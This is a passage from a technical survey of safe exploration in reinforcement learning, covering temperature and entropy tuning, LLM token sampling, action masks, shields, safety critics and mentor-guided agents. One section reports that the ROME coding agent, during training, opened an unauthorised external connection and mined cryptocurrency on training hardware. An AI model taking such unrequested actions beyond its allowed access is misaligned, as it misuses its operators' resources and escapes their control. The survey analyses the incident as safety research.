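Most current versions of SAC do not keep α fixed, however. Haarnoja and colleagues introduced a tuning step that changes α in proportion to

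H_target − H

where H is the policy's average entropy over the states it visits. Whenever the policy becomes more certain than the target allows, the temperature rises. They found that this largely removed the need to tune SAC separately for each task. They derived it from a lower limit on entropy, but *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithm with Truly-satisfied Inequality Constraint* (2023) points out that in practice it holds entropy at the limit instead of letting it rise above.

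A designer can then no longer use the temperature to limit the probability of a catastrophic action. Suppose the agent spends nearly all its time in states with four harmless actions, one of them better than the other three by a gap d. With a target entropy of 0.92, tuning settles at τ = d/2. While the agent estimates d at 1, the temperature is 0.5, and a catastrophic action with a gap of 10 in some rarely visited state has a probability of at most two in a billion. If the agent then learns that d is 4, the temperature rises to 2 and the bound rises to 0.7%, even though the catastrophic action's gap is still 10.

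The effect is stronger if the agent spends most of its time in dangerous states. With one safe action, one fatal action and a target entropy of 0.325, tuning raises the temperature until the fatal action has a probability of 0.1, whether the gap between the actions' values is 10 or 10,000. If the target were 0.92, no temperature could reach it, because the entropy of a choice between two actions is at most 0.69. *Decoupling regularization from the action space* (2024) warns that the temperature then grows to infinity, which can happen when an agent gets caught in a loop of states with few actions. The agent would end up choosing the safe and fatal actions with equal probability.

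The designer can still lower the entropy target. For safety-critical control, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests a more conservative target or a separate safety layer. But a target for average entropy does not determine the probability of any particular action.

### Entropy can also keep an agent away from danger

An entropy bonus can make an agent safer by changing which states it visits. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, call an action viable if the agent can still avoid failure indefinitely after taking it. In a state with v viable actions, a policy that takes only those actions has an entropy of at most ln v. On a grid with four moves, this limit is 1.39 in open space and 1.10 next to a cliff, where only three moves are viable. The maximum entropy bonus per step is therefore 0.29α lower beside the cliff, where α is the bonus's weight.

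The agent incurs this penalty however small the chance of a fall, so it has an incentive, which an ordinary Boltzmann SARSA agent lacks, to stay away from the edge.

Massiani and colleagues first computed optimal policies on a small grid with three cliff squares in the bottom row, a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.95. As the temperature rose, the most likely route moved farther from the cliff and took longer. When the agent maximised entropy alone, its most likely route from the left side led to the top corner instead of the goal.

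These policies could not enter the cliff. When Massiani and colleagues replaced the barrier with a penalty, they proved that a large enough penalty brings the probability of every unviable action below any chosen positive limit. The penalty has to grow with the temperature α, and with a fixed penalty, an agent with a higher temperature was less safe. On their grid, an agent that falls stays trapped but keeps receiving an entropy bonus, worth up to 28α in total, and no longer loses 1 unit of reward per step. Automatic temperature tuning could therefore make a penalty that was large enough at the start of training too small later.

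Massiani and colleagues then trained SAC on two simulated robots at ten fixed temperatures, with 25 random seeds per temperature. In the pendulum task, the reward encouraged the agent to lean at 40 degrees, where its motor was too weak to hold it, and falling past 90 degrees incurred a penalty of 90. The hopper was a one-legged robot that had to move forward without falling. Training included no outside disturbances. In the tests, they took each policy's most likely action and added random noise to it. The table gives the share of 100 test episodes without a failure, averaged over the seeds.

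| Training temperature α | Pendulum, noise up to 1.0 | Pendulum, noise up to 1.6 | Hopper, noise up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The pendulum's motor range was −2 to 2, so a noise level of 1.0 is half the motor's maximum strength. Agents trained at higher temperatures stood more upright and earned less reward. The hopper results varied widely between seeds, and at high temperatures some hoppers learned to stand still.

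These tests measure how well the finished policies withstand disturbances, not how often the agent fails during training. During training the agent samples from the softmax, so a higher temperature also makes its own actions noisier. Whether the extra distance from danger outweighs the extra noise probably depends on the penalty. Massiani and colleagues advise against lowering the temperature during training if robustness matters, which conflicts with the cooling schedules needed to stay within a risk budget.

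If failure ends the episode, the agent loses all later entropy, which Massiani and colleagues treat as an extra penalty. But entropy can be negative for continuous actions. The usual SAC target is minus the number of action dimensions, or −3 for the hopper. With γ = 0.99, staying alive at that target subtracts about 300α from the agent's soft value, so the entropy term rewards falling over.

Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) found in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* that maximising entropy can make an agent fail at control problems that need precise, low-entropy actions, even where algorithms without an entropy term succeed.

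### Sampling text one token at a time

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its state is all the text so far, and its actions are the tokens in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes sampling from a softmax of the logits divided by a temperature as the most basic form of exploration in training these models.

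In GRPO, a common training method, the model writes a group of responses to each prompt and a program scores them. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used groups of 8 or 16. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result sets how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of the tokens in that response.

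Like reward clipping, this division can remove the effect of a penalty's size. If seven of eight responses score 1 and the eighth causes an accident, the eighth gets a normalised score of −2.65 whether the penalty was 1 or 1,000. Raising the penalty for deleting a database may therefore make no difference to the update.

Epsilon-greedy would be impractical for choosing tokens. With ε = 0.01, a response of 2,000 tokens would contain about 20 tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, and only about two responses in a billion would contain none. Most of these tokens would be nonsense in context, and the model would have to continue from them. To keep nine responses in ten free of random tokens, ε would have to be about 0.00005. Uniform draws alone would almost never produce a harmful command, since the probability of drawing ten specific tokens in a row would be about 10⁻⁷⁰ at ε = 0.01. But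 a single random token could change the file name in a command the model was already writing.

Softmax sampling makes each implausible token rare, but there are so many that their combined probability matters. Suppose 100,000 tokens all have logits 20 below that of the best one. At a temperature of 0.6, fewer than one in a million 2,000-token responses would contain any of them. At 1.0, a response of that length would contain 0.4 on average, and at 1.2 more than 11. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) lists nonsensical tokens and hallucinations as risks of a high temperature.

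Developers often cut off the low-probability tail of a language model's token distribution. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The remaining tokens get a probability of exactly zero, whereas epsilon-greedy and Boltzmann exploration give every available action a nonzero probability. But both sampling methods remove tokens according to the probabilities the model assigns, so they never remove the most likely token, even if it begins a harmful command.

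### Training temperatures and entropy levels

Liu and colleagues compared three temperatures for training a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics. They measured the percentage of correct answers on problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. The model scored 48.4% before this training.

| Training temperature | Entropy at the start | Entropy at the end | AIME 2025 score |
|---|---|---|---|
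| 0.6 | 0.15 | below 0.2 | 52.4 |
| 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 56.8 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 56.7 |

Liu and colleagues recommend a temperature that keeps entropy near 0.3, which is about as uncertain as an even choice among 1.35 tokens. The run with the highest temperature began with the highest entropy but ended with much lower entropy than the run with the middle temperature. They conjecture that sampling at a temperature of 1.0 lowered the early rewards and so led training to sharpen the logits. Unlike fixed action values, the logits can adapt during training and cancel much of a change in temperature.

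Later work has used higher temperatures. *TGRL* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) samples one response per prompt at a temperature of 0.3 and three at 1.2, and reports that anything from 1.0 to 1.6 worked well for the three higher-temperature responses. With ordinary GRPO, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.2 improved a 14-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score only from 66.5 to 67.0. An entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.0001 raised it to 67.8, but a coefficient of 0.001 lowered it to 66.7.

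Without such measures, entropy often falls during training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a search agent whose entropy dropped from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, by which time it had stopped exploring. *Internalize the Temperature* (2026) calls this entropy collapse a recurring bottleneck. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) tested two rules that work much like SAC's tuning, raising the sampling temperature by 0.05, or by 5%, whenever entropy falls below its starting value. Both prevented the collapse, but neither significantly improved performance.

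Temperature has less influence on what the model finally learns. Hwang and Hwang studied models rewarded for agreeing with the majority of their own answers, which tends to make one answer take over even when it is wrong. They conclude that a higher sampling temperature changes how fast this happens but not whether it does. A large enough bonus for rare answers can prevent it. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), training with one reward based on the model's own token entropy collapsed into short responses at temperatures of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. If the reward favours a bad behaviour, changing the temperature may not stop the model from learning it.

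### Why a limit on tokens does not limit actions

For an agent that uses tools, the dangerous choice is usually a whole command. Zhang, Geng and colleagues separate ordinary text, which leaves the outside world unchanged, from actions that call a tool or change the environment. The model produces both in the same stream of tokens.

The probability of an action is the sum of the probabilities of every text that would carry it out. If an agent can write a harmful command in 10,000 ways, limiting each version to one in a million allows a total probability of up to 1%. Multiplying the limits for separate tokens doesn't help much, because once the agent has written the first unusual token, the rest of the command may have a probability close to 1.

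Lowering the temperature can make a harmful action more likely. Suppose a model gives one harmful command a probability of 10% and divides the other 90% equally among 30 ways of writing a safe one, each with a different first token. If the rest of each command is certain after its first token, the harmful command's probability rises to 27% at a temperature of 0.5. It approaches 100% as the temperature approaches 0, because the harmful command is more likely than any one version of the safe command.

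Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026) argue in *DORA Explorer* that a higher temperature may change only the wording of an action, or make it invalid. They tested the language model Llama 3.1 8B on a bandit problem in 20 runs of 500 steps. The model chose the best option only 10% of the time at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. At 1.5 it did so 68% of the time, but it also produced more invalid actions. Their method generates several complete actions and applies a Boltzmann rule to choose among them. It scores the actions using the model's token probabilities, so the rule favours a harmful action if the model assigns it a high probability.

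### Incidents during training

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, an agent that writes and runs code. The first warning of unsafe behaviour came when a cloud provider's firewall flagged traffic from the training servers. The team matched the alerts to episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The agent had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside address and used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was requested in the prompts or required for the tasks.

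Random tokens alone cannot plausibly explain the behaviour, because working commands required a long series of correct tokens. Sampling could still have produced the first step, after which the model could have continued competently. A first step with a probability of one in 100,000 per trajectory (one complete attempt at a task) would occur about ten times in a million trajectories. Alternatively, training could have made such steps likely even if they contributed nothing to the task, because a reward for success may also reinforce unnecessary steps.

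The evidence is mixed. The violations recurred across several runs, and the team attributes them to reinforcement learning, calling them "instrumental side effects" of autonomous tool use. But the alerts were intermittent and showed no clear pattern over time, whereas a habit that training kept reinforcing should become more frequent. Restarting the agent from the logged situations at several temperatures, with copies of the model from before and after reinforcement learning, would help distinguish the two explanations.

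The effect of lowering the temperature depends on how likely the harmful step already is. Suppose the agent faces one relevant decision per trajectory, between a harmful step and a safe one. If the harmful step has a probability of one in 100,000 at a temperature of 1, sampling at 0.6 lowers the expected number of harmful steps in a million trajectories from 10 to about 0.005. If training has raised the probability to 60%, sampling at 0.6 increases it to 66%, and always taking the most likely step makes the harmful step certain. The ROME team responded by creating training examples in which the agent meets similar hazards and acts safely, which changes the policy itself.

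In the second, less dramatic incident, Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to solve code-breaking puzzles by running Python programs, as described in *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*. Some of its programs tried to hold every possible six-character string in memory, which crashed the container (the isolated environment where the code ran).

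A program that lists every candidate is a coherent plan, so token noise is again an unlikely cause. Reinforcement learning was not necessary either, because when Muzsai and colleagues tested models before this training, smaller ones also wrote brute-force programs that exhausted the memory, especially when they received hints. The reward probably did little to discourage such programs. It gave 1 for the right answer, 0.5 for code that ran without error, 0.2 for a valid tool call and 0.1 for the right format, with no term for memory use. An agent could lose the points for running code and for the answer if its program caused a crash, but that is a small penalty for crashing the whole environment.

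A lower temperature would not have prevented these crashes if brute force was the model's most likely plan. Muzsai and colleagues recommend limits on running time, memory and permitted instructions, which would contain a brute-force program whether it was a rare sample or the model's most likely response.

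## Limits that do not depend on the agent's reward values

Limits on memory or permitted instructions remove actions from the agent's choices instead of making them less likely. Boltzmann and epsilon-greedy exploration can both choose among the remaining actions, and a removed action has probability zero at any ε or τ. The difficulty is knowing which actions to remove. That knowledge can come from a designer, a model of the dangers, a network trained on earlier failures, a cautious policy that already works, or a mentor who answers questions.

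### Action masks

An action mask lists the actions the agent may take in each state. With m′ permitted actions, epsilon-greedy takes the best of them with probability 1 − ε + ε/m′ and each of the others with probability ε/m′. Boltzmann exploration keeps its formula but sums over only the permitted actions. If a mask forbids going right in the outermost row, the robot beside the drop goes forward with probability 0.933 at ε = 0.1 and makes each detour with probability 0.033. It never falls, even if a faulty estimate ranks the drop highest.

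A correct mask also makes GLIE compatible with a risk budget. The agent can try every permitted action infinitely often, and under the usual conditions it learns the best policy the mask allows.

But someone has to know which actions are catastrophic and in which states. If the mask covers only 38 of the robot's 40 exposed steps, the chance of at least one fall at ε = 0.1 drops from 64% to 5%, and the remaining risk still depends on the exploration rule.

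A mask that wrongly blocks a safe action can make a catastrophic action it fails to block more likely. Suppose three actions are worth 10, 2 and 0, and the mask fails to block the last, which is catastrophic. At τ = 1, a Boltzmann agent takes the catastrophic action with a probability of about 0.00005. If the mask wrongly blocks the action worth 10, the best remaining action is worth only 2 more than the catastrophic one, and the probability rises to 0.12. Under epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1, the same error raises the probability only from 0.033 to 0.05.

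The mask must also apply to the Q-learning target, because an action that the agent never takes keeps its starting value. On the cliff grid, with values starting at 0 and a reward of −1 per step, the forbidden downward move would always look best if the target were unmasked. Moving to a square above the cliff would then seem to be worth −1 + 0 = −1. Moving to the square above the goal, where the best move is correctly valued at −1, would seem to be worth −1 + (−1) = −2. The agent would therefore turn back just before the goal and wander along the edge.

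### Shields

A program can also compute the permitted actions. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, start from a requirement written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. From this they build a shield, a system that enforces the requirement while the agent learns. For a requirement such as "never go over the edge", a standard calculation works backwards through a model of the task:

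1. Mark every catastrophic state as lost.
2. Mark an action as unsafe if any of its possible outcomes is a lost state.
3. Mark a state as lost if all its actions are unsafe.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

A model of the environment can be used to block every action that might lead to a state from which the agent can't be sure of avoiding catastrophe. An agent that starts outside those states and takes only unblocked actions never reaches a catastrophe, whatever its exploration rule. The model can leave out rewards and probabilities, but it must include every outcome that can occur. This method can block an action that does no immediate harm but leaves no way out, such as placing a bomb in a dead end in *Bomberman*.

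Alshiekh and colleagues describe a shield that either gives the agent a list of safe actions before each choice, or checks the agent's choice afterwards and replaces it only if it would violate the requirement. Which design is used affects exploration. With a list, the robot at ε = 0.1 tries each detour with probability 0.033. If the shield instead replaces every attempt to go right with a move to the left, the robot goes left with probability 0.05 and back with probability 0.025.

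Small random disturbances can make a shield useless. If every move has some chance of carrying the robot one tile to the right instead, no tile in the outermost row is safe except the charger. The next row is also unsafe because the robot could slip into the outermost one, and so on across the platform. The shield ends up blocking every action, however small the chance of slipping. The designer then has to accept some risk and block only actions whose probability of failure exceeds a threshold, which requires knowing those probabilities.

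When the agent cannot see the full state, a shield can allow only actions that are safe in every state the agent might be in, as in the experiments of Carr and colleagues. If the delivery robot's alarm sometimes missed people, such a shield would never let the robot through the closed door, because someone could be there even when the alarm was silent.

### Capped and sparse softmax

A designer who only suspects an action can cap its probability instead of removing it. Atarashi, Oyama and colleagues (2026), in *Probability Bounding*, define a box-constrained softmax, which chooses the probabilities p that maximise

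Σ_a p_a Q(s,a) + τH(p)

subject to a lower and an upper limit on each p_a. H is the entropy. Without the limits, the solution is the ordinary softmax. With upper limits only, the algorithm fixes some actions at their caps and scales the ordinary softmax weights of the others so that everything adds up to 1.

In the earlier example with values 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and −1, Boltzmann exploration at τ = 1 gives the last action a probability of 0.047. Capping that probability at 0.001 changes the four probabilities to 0.367, 0.332, 0.300 and 0.001. The cap holds however wrong the values are. If a single catastrophic action is capped at 10⁻⁸, the chance of taking it over a million exposed steps stays within a risk budget of 1%, even if errors give that action the highest estimated value.

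The designer still has to specify which action to cap. A single cap for all m actions cannot be lower than 1/m, since the probabilities must sum to 1. Atarashi and colleagues developed the function to correct over- and underconfident classifiers, so their experiments do not test it as an exploration rule.

Sparsemax, another replacement for the softmax, gives some actions a probability of exactly zero. It subtracts a common threshold from every Q/τ, sets negative results to zero, and chooses the threshold so that the rest add up to 1. Any action whose Q-value is at least τ below the highest gets zero. In the same example at τ = 1, the probabilities are 0.43, 0.33, 0.23 and 0.

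Whether sparsemax gives an action zero probability still depends on the agent's reward estimates. If all the values start at 0, sparsemax picks each of the m actions with probability 1/m, including the catastrophic one. It can also drop a good action after one unlucky result and never try it again. Sparsemax is therefore closer to a Boltzmann schedule that stops choosing actions with large gaps than to a mask.

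### Safety critics

If the dangerous actions aren't known in advance, a second network can learn to estimate which ones they are. The intrinsic-fear model described earlier used such a network to change the agent's values, whereas a safety critic uses its estimates to remove actions directly.

In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) train a critic, Q_safe(s,a), to estimate the discounted probability of a future failure. The critic's training target is 1 if the current state is a failure and γ_safe Q_safe(s′,a′) otherwise, where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The agent samples from its usual policy, restricted to actions whose estimate is at or below a threshold.

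The critic needs examples of failure, so training has two phases. In the first, the agent learns an easier task in a setting where failures are tolerable, such as a simulator, and tries actions whose estimated risk is just below the threshold to locate the boundary. In the second, the agent learns the real task. It samples several candidate actions, discards those above the threshold and chooses among the rest. If none passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk.

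Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the discounted probability of failure stays within the threshold throughout the second phase, under four assumptions:

- The critic is exact for every state and action the agent has experienced.
- Any action that can lead directly to a failure does so with a probability above the threshold.
- The first phase covers all the states and actions that occur in the second.
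- Every safe state has an action that can lead to another safe state.

The second assumption excludes rare accidents. With a threshold of 5%, the critic would always permit the shortcut that causes an accident once in a thousand tries. Discounting can also hide distant failures. At γ_safe = 0.9, a failure that is certain to happen 30 steps ahead counts as a risk of only 4%, which is below the threshold.

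The experiments compared the method with ordinary SAC and earlier safe learning methods in three simulated tasks. With the new method, the agent fell 1% of the time while learning to cross or bypass a bridge between lava pits. A four-legged robot that had practised running at 0.3 metres per second fell about 5% of the time while learning to run at 0.4, about a third as often as one trained with SAC. A robot hand rotating a cube dropped it least often with the new method, but its final performance was better with SAC. These reductions are useful, but a 5% failure rate over 1,000 episodes would still mean about 50 falls.

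In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) remove the need for a separate practice phase and assume only a signal that marks each failure. They train the critic to overestimate risk by raising its estimates for actions that the current policy would choose and lowering them for actions already in the data. Actions with little data therefore tend to look more dangerous, whereas ordinary Q-learning estimates tend to be too optimistic.

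Their bound on the probability of failure after each policy update contains the term

√(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)²

where δ limits how far one update can change the policy (it is not the risk budget here) and ε_C is the largest average change in failure risk that the new policy's actions cause in any state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this term is about 1,400ε_C. Unless ε_C is tiny or the critic's overestimation offsets the term, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. A separate theorem limits the total number of failures to the order of √T over T steps if the designer tightens the threshold over time. That number can still grow without limit.

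In simulated navigation, pushing and walking tasks, the method cut failure rates during training by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods. One baseline's only protection was a reward penalty of 10 for each failure, and it failed more often than the agent with the critic. But the agent with the critic still failed even when the permitted failure probability was set to zero, mainly because the critic was inaccurate early in training. Average failures per episode fell below the chosen limit only after about 500 episodes. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that starts with no data must fail a few times before the critic can learn anything.

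The exploration rule still matters because the critic can only select from actions the policy proposes. Their agent draws up to 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. If only one action is safe, 100 draws will include it 63% of the time when the policy gives it a probability of 0.01, but only 1% of the time when that probability is 0.0001. A low temperature can therefore leave the critic with no safe action to select.

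When a method samples from all the permitted actions, the exploration rule also determines how much of the permitted risk the agent takes. Suppose two actions with failure probabilities of 0.1% and 4.9% are both under a 5% threshold, and their reward values are almost equal. Boltzmann exploration at τ = 1 chooses each about half the time, for an average risk of 2.5%. Epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 has an average risk of 0.3% if the safer action has the slightly higher reward value and 4.7% if the riskier one does.

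### Falling back on a cautious policy

SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), starts with a policy that is safe but not very good, which might come from a simulator or existing data. The algorithm lets the agent try something better as long as the safe policy could still take over safely.

Each dangerous event has a cost, and the designer sets a limit on the expected discounted cost per episode. Before every action, the algorithm checks whether

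cost so far + γᵗ × pessimistic future cost < limit

where t is the current step. The pessimistic future cost is an estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action now and following the cautious policy from then on. It comes from a learned model of the environment, with an extra penalty wherever the model is uncertain. If the check fails, the agent follows the cautious policy instead. Each permitted action has therefore already passed a test that includes the cost of retreating afterwards.

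Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every training episode. Their assumptions are substantial:

- The cautious policy meets the limit in every environment consistent with the agent's initial knowledge.
- The environment changes smoothly with the state and action, within known bounds, and its random noise is Gaussian.
- The model's stated uncertainty always covers the true dynamics.

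A limit on expected cost also differs from a risk budget for the whole run. Suppose a catastrophe costs 1 and nothing else costs anything. With γ = 0.99 and 100-step episodes, a cost limit of c allows a catastrophe probability of up to 2.7c per episode. Keeping the total risk to 1% over 1,000 episodes would require c to be about 0.000004, and that 1% would also have to include the small chance that the guarantee fails.

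SOOPER's safety check often blocks the best policy at first, because the model is uncertain and the check is pessimistic. To reduce this uncertainty, the agent plans inside its model with a bonus for visiting uncertain states and actions. A planned trajectory ends as soon as it would trigger the cautious policy, with a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of that policy's return. Data from the real episodes make the model more certain, so the check permits more. Under the assumptions above, the average shortfall from the best safe policy shrinks to zero as the number of episodes grows.

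This moves much of the exploration into simulation, where the policy can try dangerous actions at any temperature and a mistake only wastes computing time. In the real environment, if a proposed action fails the check, the agent retreats instead of causing an accident, so too much randomness mainly reduces reward.

SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training in five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those used to train the cautious policy. It matched or beat every baseline that also stayed within the limit, including SAILR, an earlier method with a backup policy. It also worked in a task with camera images and in one where the cautious policy was learned from two million recorded steps.

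The hardware test is more persuasive. A remote-controlled race car, making 60 decisions a second, had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Across five training runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of the initial policy and kept the measured cost within the limit. But the simulated results are averages over batches of 128 trajectories, so they do not show how many individual accidents occurred. The implementation measures uncertainty by how much several neural networks disagree, and the theorem applies only if that measure is reliable.

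SOOPER resets the agent after every episode. Wendl and colleagues leave open the problem of learning in a single run without resets, where one mistake can end training.

### Asking a mentor

Without resets, an agent that knows nothing in advance can face a choice between one action that leads to high reward forever and another that leads to low reward forever. It cannot tell which is which, and it cannot undo its choice. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The agent in that paper can ask someone who knows, as can Mentee, the mentor-guided agent of Cohen and colleagues.

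The mentor answers a question by showing what they would do in the current state. The agent learns only from these answers and never observes rewards or probabilities of catastrophe. To avoid asking forever, it has to reuse old answers in new states, which requires an assumption called local generalisation. If s and s′ are two states, then using the mentor's action for s′ in s changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most

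L × distance between s and s′

where L is a constant. With L = 0.1 and a distance of 0.01, the borrowed action adds at most 0.001 to the risk. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3.0 and 3.1 millimetres wide, which probably carry similar cancer risks. If the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, a measure of distance based on width alone would violate the assumption.

Local generalisation alone does not guarantee safety. Plaut and colleagues (2024) proved that any algorithm whose rate of questions to its mentor falls to zero is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. Their proof divides the states into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so an answer in one section gives the agent no information about the next.

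With L = 1, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections remain unexplored. A wrong guess adds only 0.000025 to the risk of catastrophe on average. But over a million steps, if half the guesses are wrong, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 0.00001.

The positive result therefore also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The 2024 algorithm works roughly as follows:

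1. Start with a set of candidate policies that approximates this class, all with equal weight.
2. With a small probability, ask the mentor and reduce the weight of every candidate that disagrees with the answer.
3. Otherwise, draw a candidate at random in proportion to its weight and see which action it proposes.
4. Find the most similar state in which an earlier request for help produced that same action. If it is too far away, ask the mentor. If it is close enough, take the action.

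Step 3 is a form of Boltzmann sampling. A candidate policy's weight is proportional to exp(−η × number of recorded disagreements), where η sets how strongly each disagreement counts. This is a softmax over policies at a temperature of 1/η, with disagreements in place of reward values. The random choice can still pick the wrong action, but step 4 limits how dangerous that action can be.

In the proof, learning from the mentor keeps the number of mistakes small, and the distance check limits how much each one can add to the risk of catastrophe. Together, these limits imply that the agent's total risk of catastrophe exceeds the mentor's by an amount that shrinks to zero as the planned run gets longer. The share of steps on which the agent asks for help also goes to zero. For longer runs, the algorithm uses a stricter definition of "close enough" in the distance check.

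The 2025 paper extends this from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an agent that enters Hell gets no credit for doing as well as possible there. The proof splits the shortfall into the loss from reaching worse states than the mentor would and the loss from choosing worse actions in the states the agent reaches. Avoiding catastrophe in the earlier sense keeps both losses small enough that the average shortfall per step goes to zero. Earlier reward guarantees of this kind assumed a finite number of states, so an agent could eventually ask about each one.

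The guarantee takes effect very slowly. If n numbers describe each state, the new bound on the share of steps with a question shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)) over T steps. Leaving out constant factors, this gives:

| Numbers describing a state | Share of steps with a question, T = 1 million | Steps needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 10% | 10⁶ |
| 5 | 32% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² |

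Even 3% would mean about two questions a second for the race car. The safety bound is just as loose. With n = 1 and all constants set to 1, it allows an extra risk of catastrophe of nearly 0.5 after a million steps and about 0.03 after 10¹² steps. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, but suggest that starting with recorded data could considerably reduce the number of questions.

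The guarantee also depends on the mentor acting safely, because it measures the agent's risk against the mentor's. A mentor who causes a catastrophe once in 100,000 steps on average would almost certainly cause at least one over a million steps, and the guarantee would permit the agent to do the same. The theory assumes that the agent sees the full state and measures distances perfectly. The delivery robot cannot see behind the closed door, so every visit looks identical to it. An answer the mentor gave when nobody was behind the door would look like a perfect match when somebody was.

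Recognising unfamiliar situations is hard in practice. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in *CoinRun*, a video game in which the agent must reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right during training but could be anywhere in the tests, where the agent tended to jump over it and keep running right. A second agent, trained with the coin in varying places, acted as the mentor.

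Trinh and colleagues tried five signals for when the agent should ask for help, all taken from its softmax policy, including the policy's entropy and the probability of its most likely action. Asking for help always improved the score, but the agent asked mostly after it had reached the right-hand wall and missed the coin. For the same number of questions, asking at random times worked significantly better than any of the five signals and about as well as a separate anomaly detector.

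These tests show that a confident softmax is poor evidence that a situation is familiar, although they measured missed coins after training rather than catastrophes during it. Trinh and colleagues also trained two helpers on the test levels to decide when to ask. The helper that used the screen image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was absent. The helper that used only the agent's internal features relied on ledges instead, asking on 6.1% of steps when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. The agent had apparently never learned to represent the coin, because running right had always been enough.
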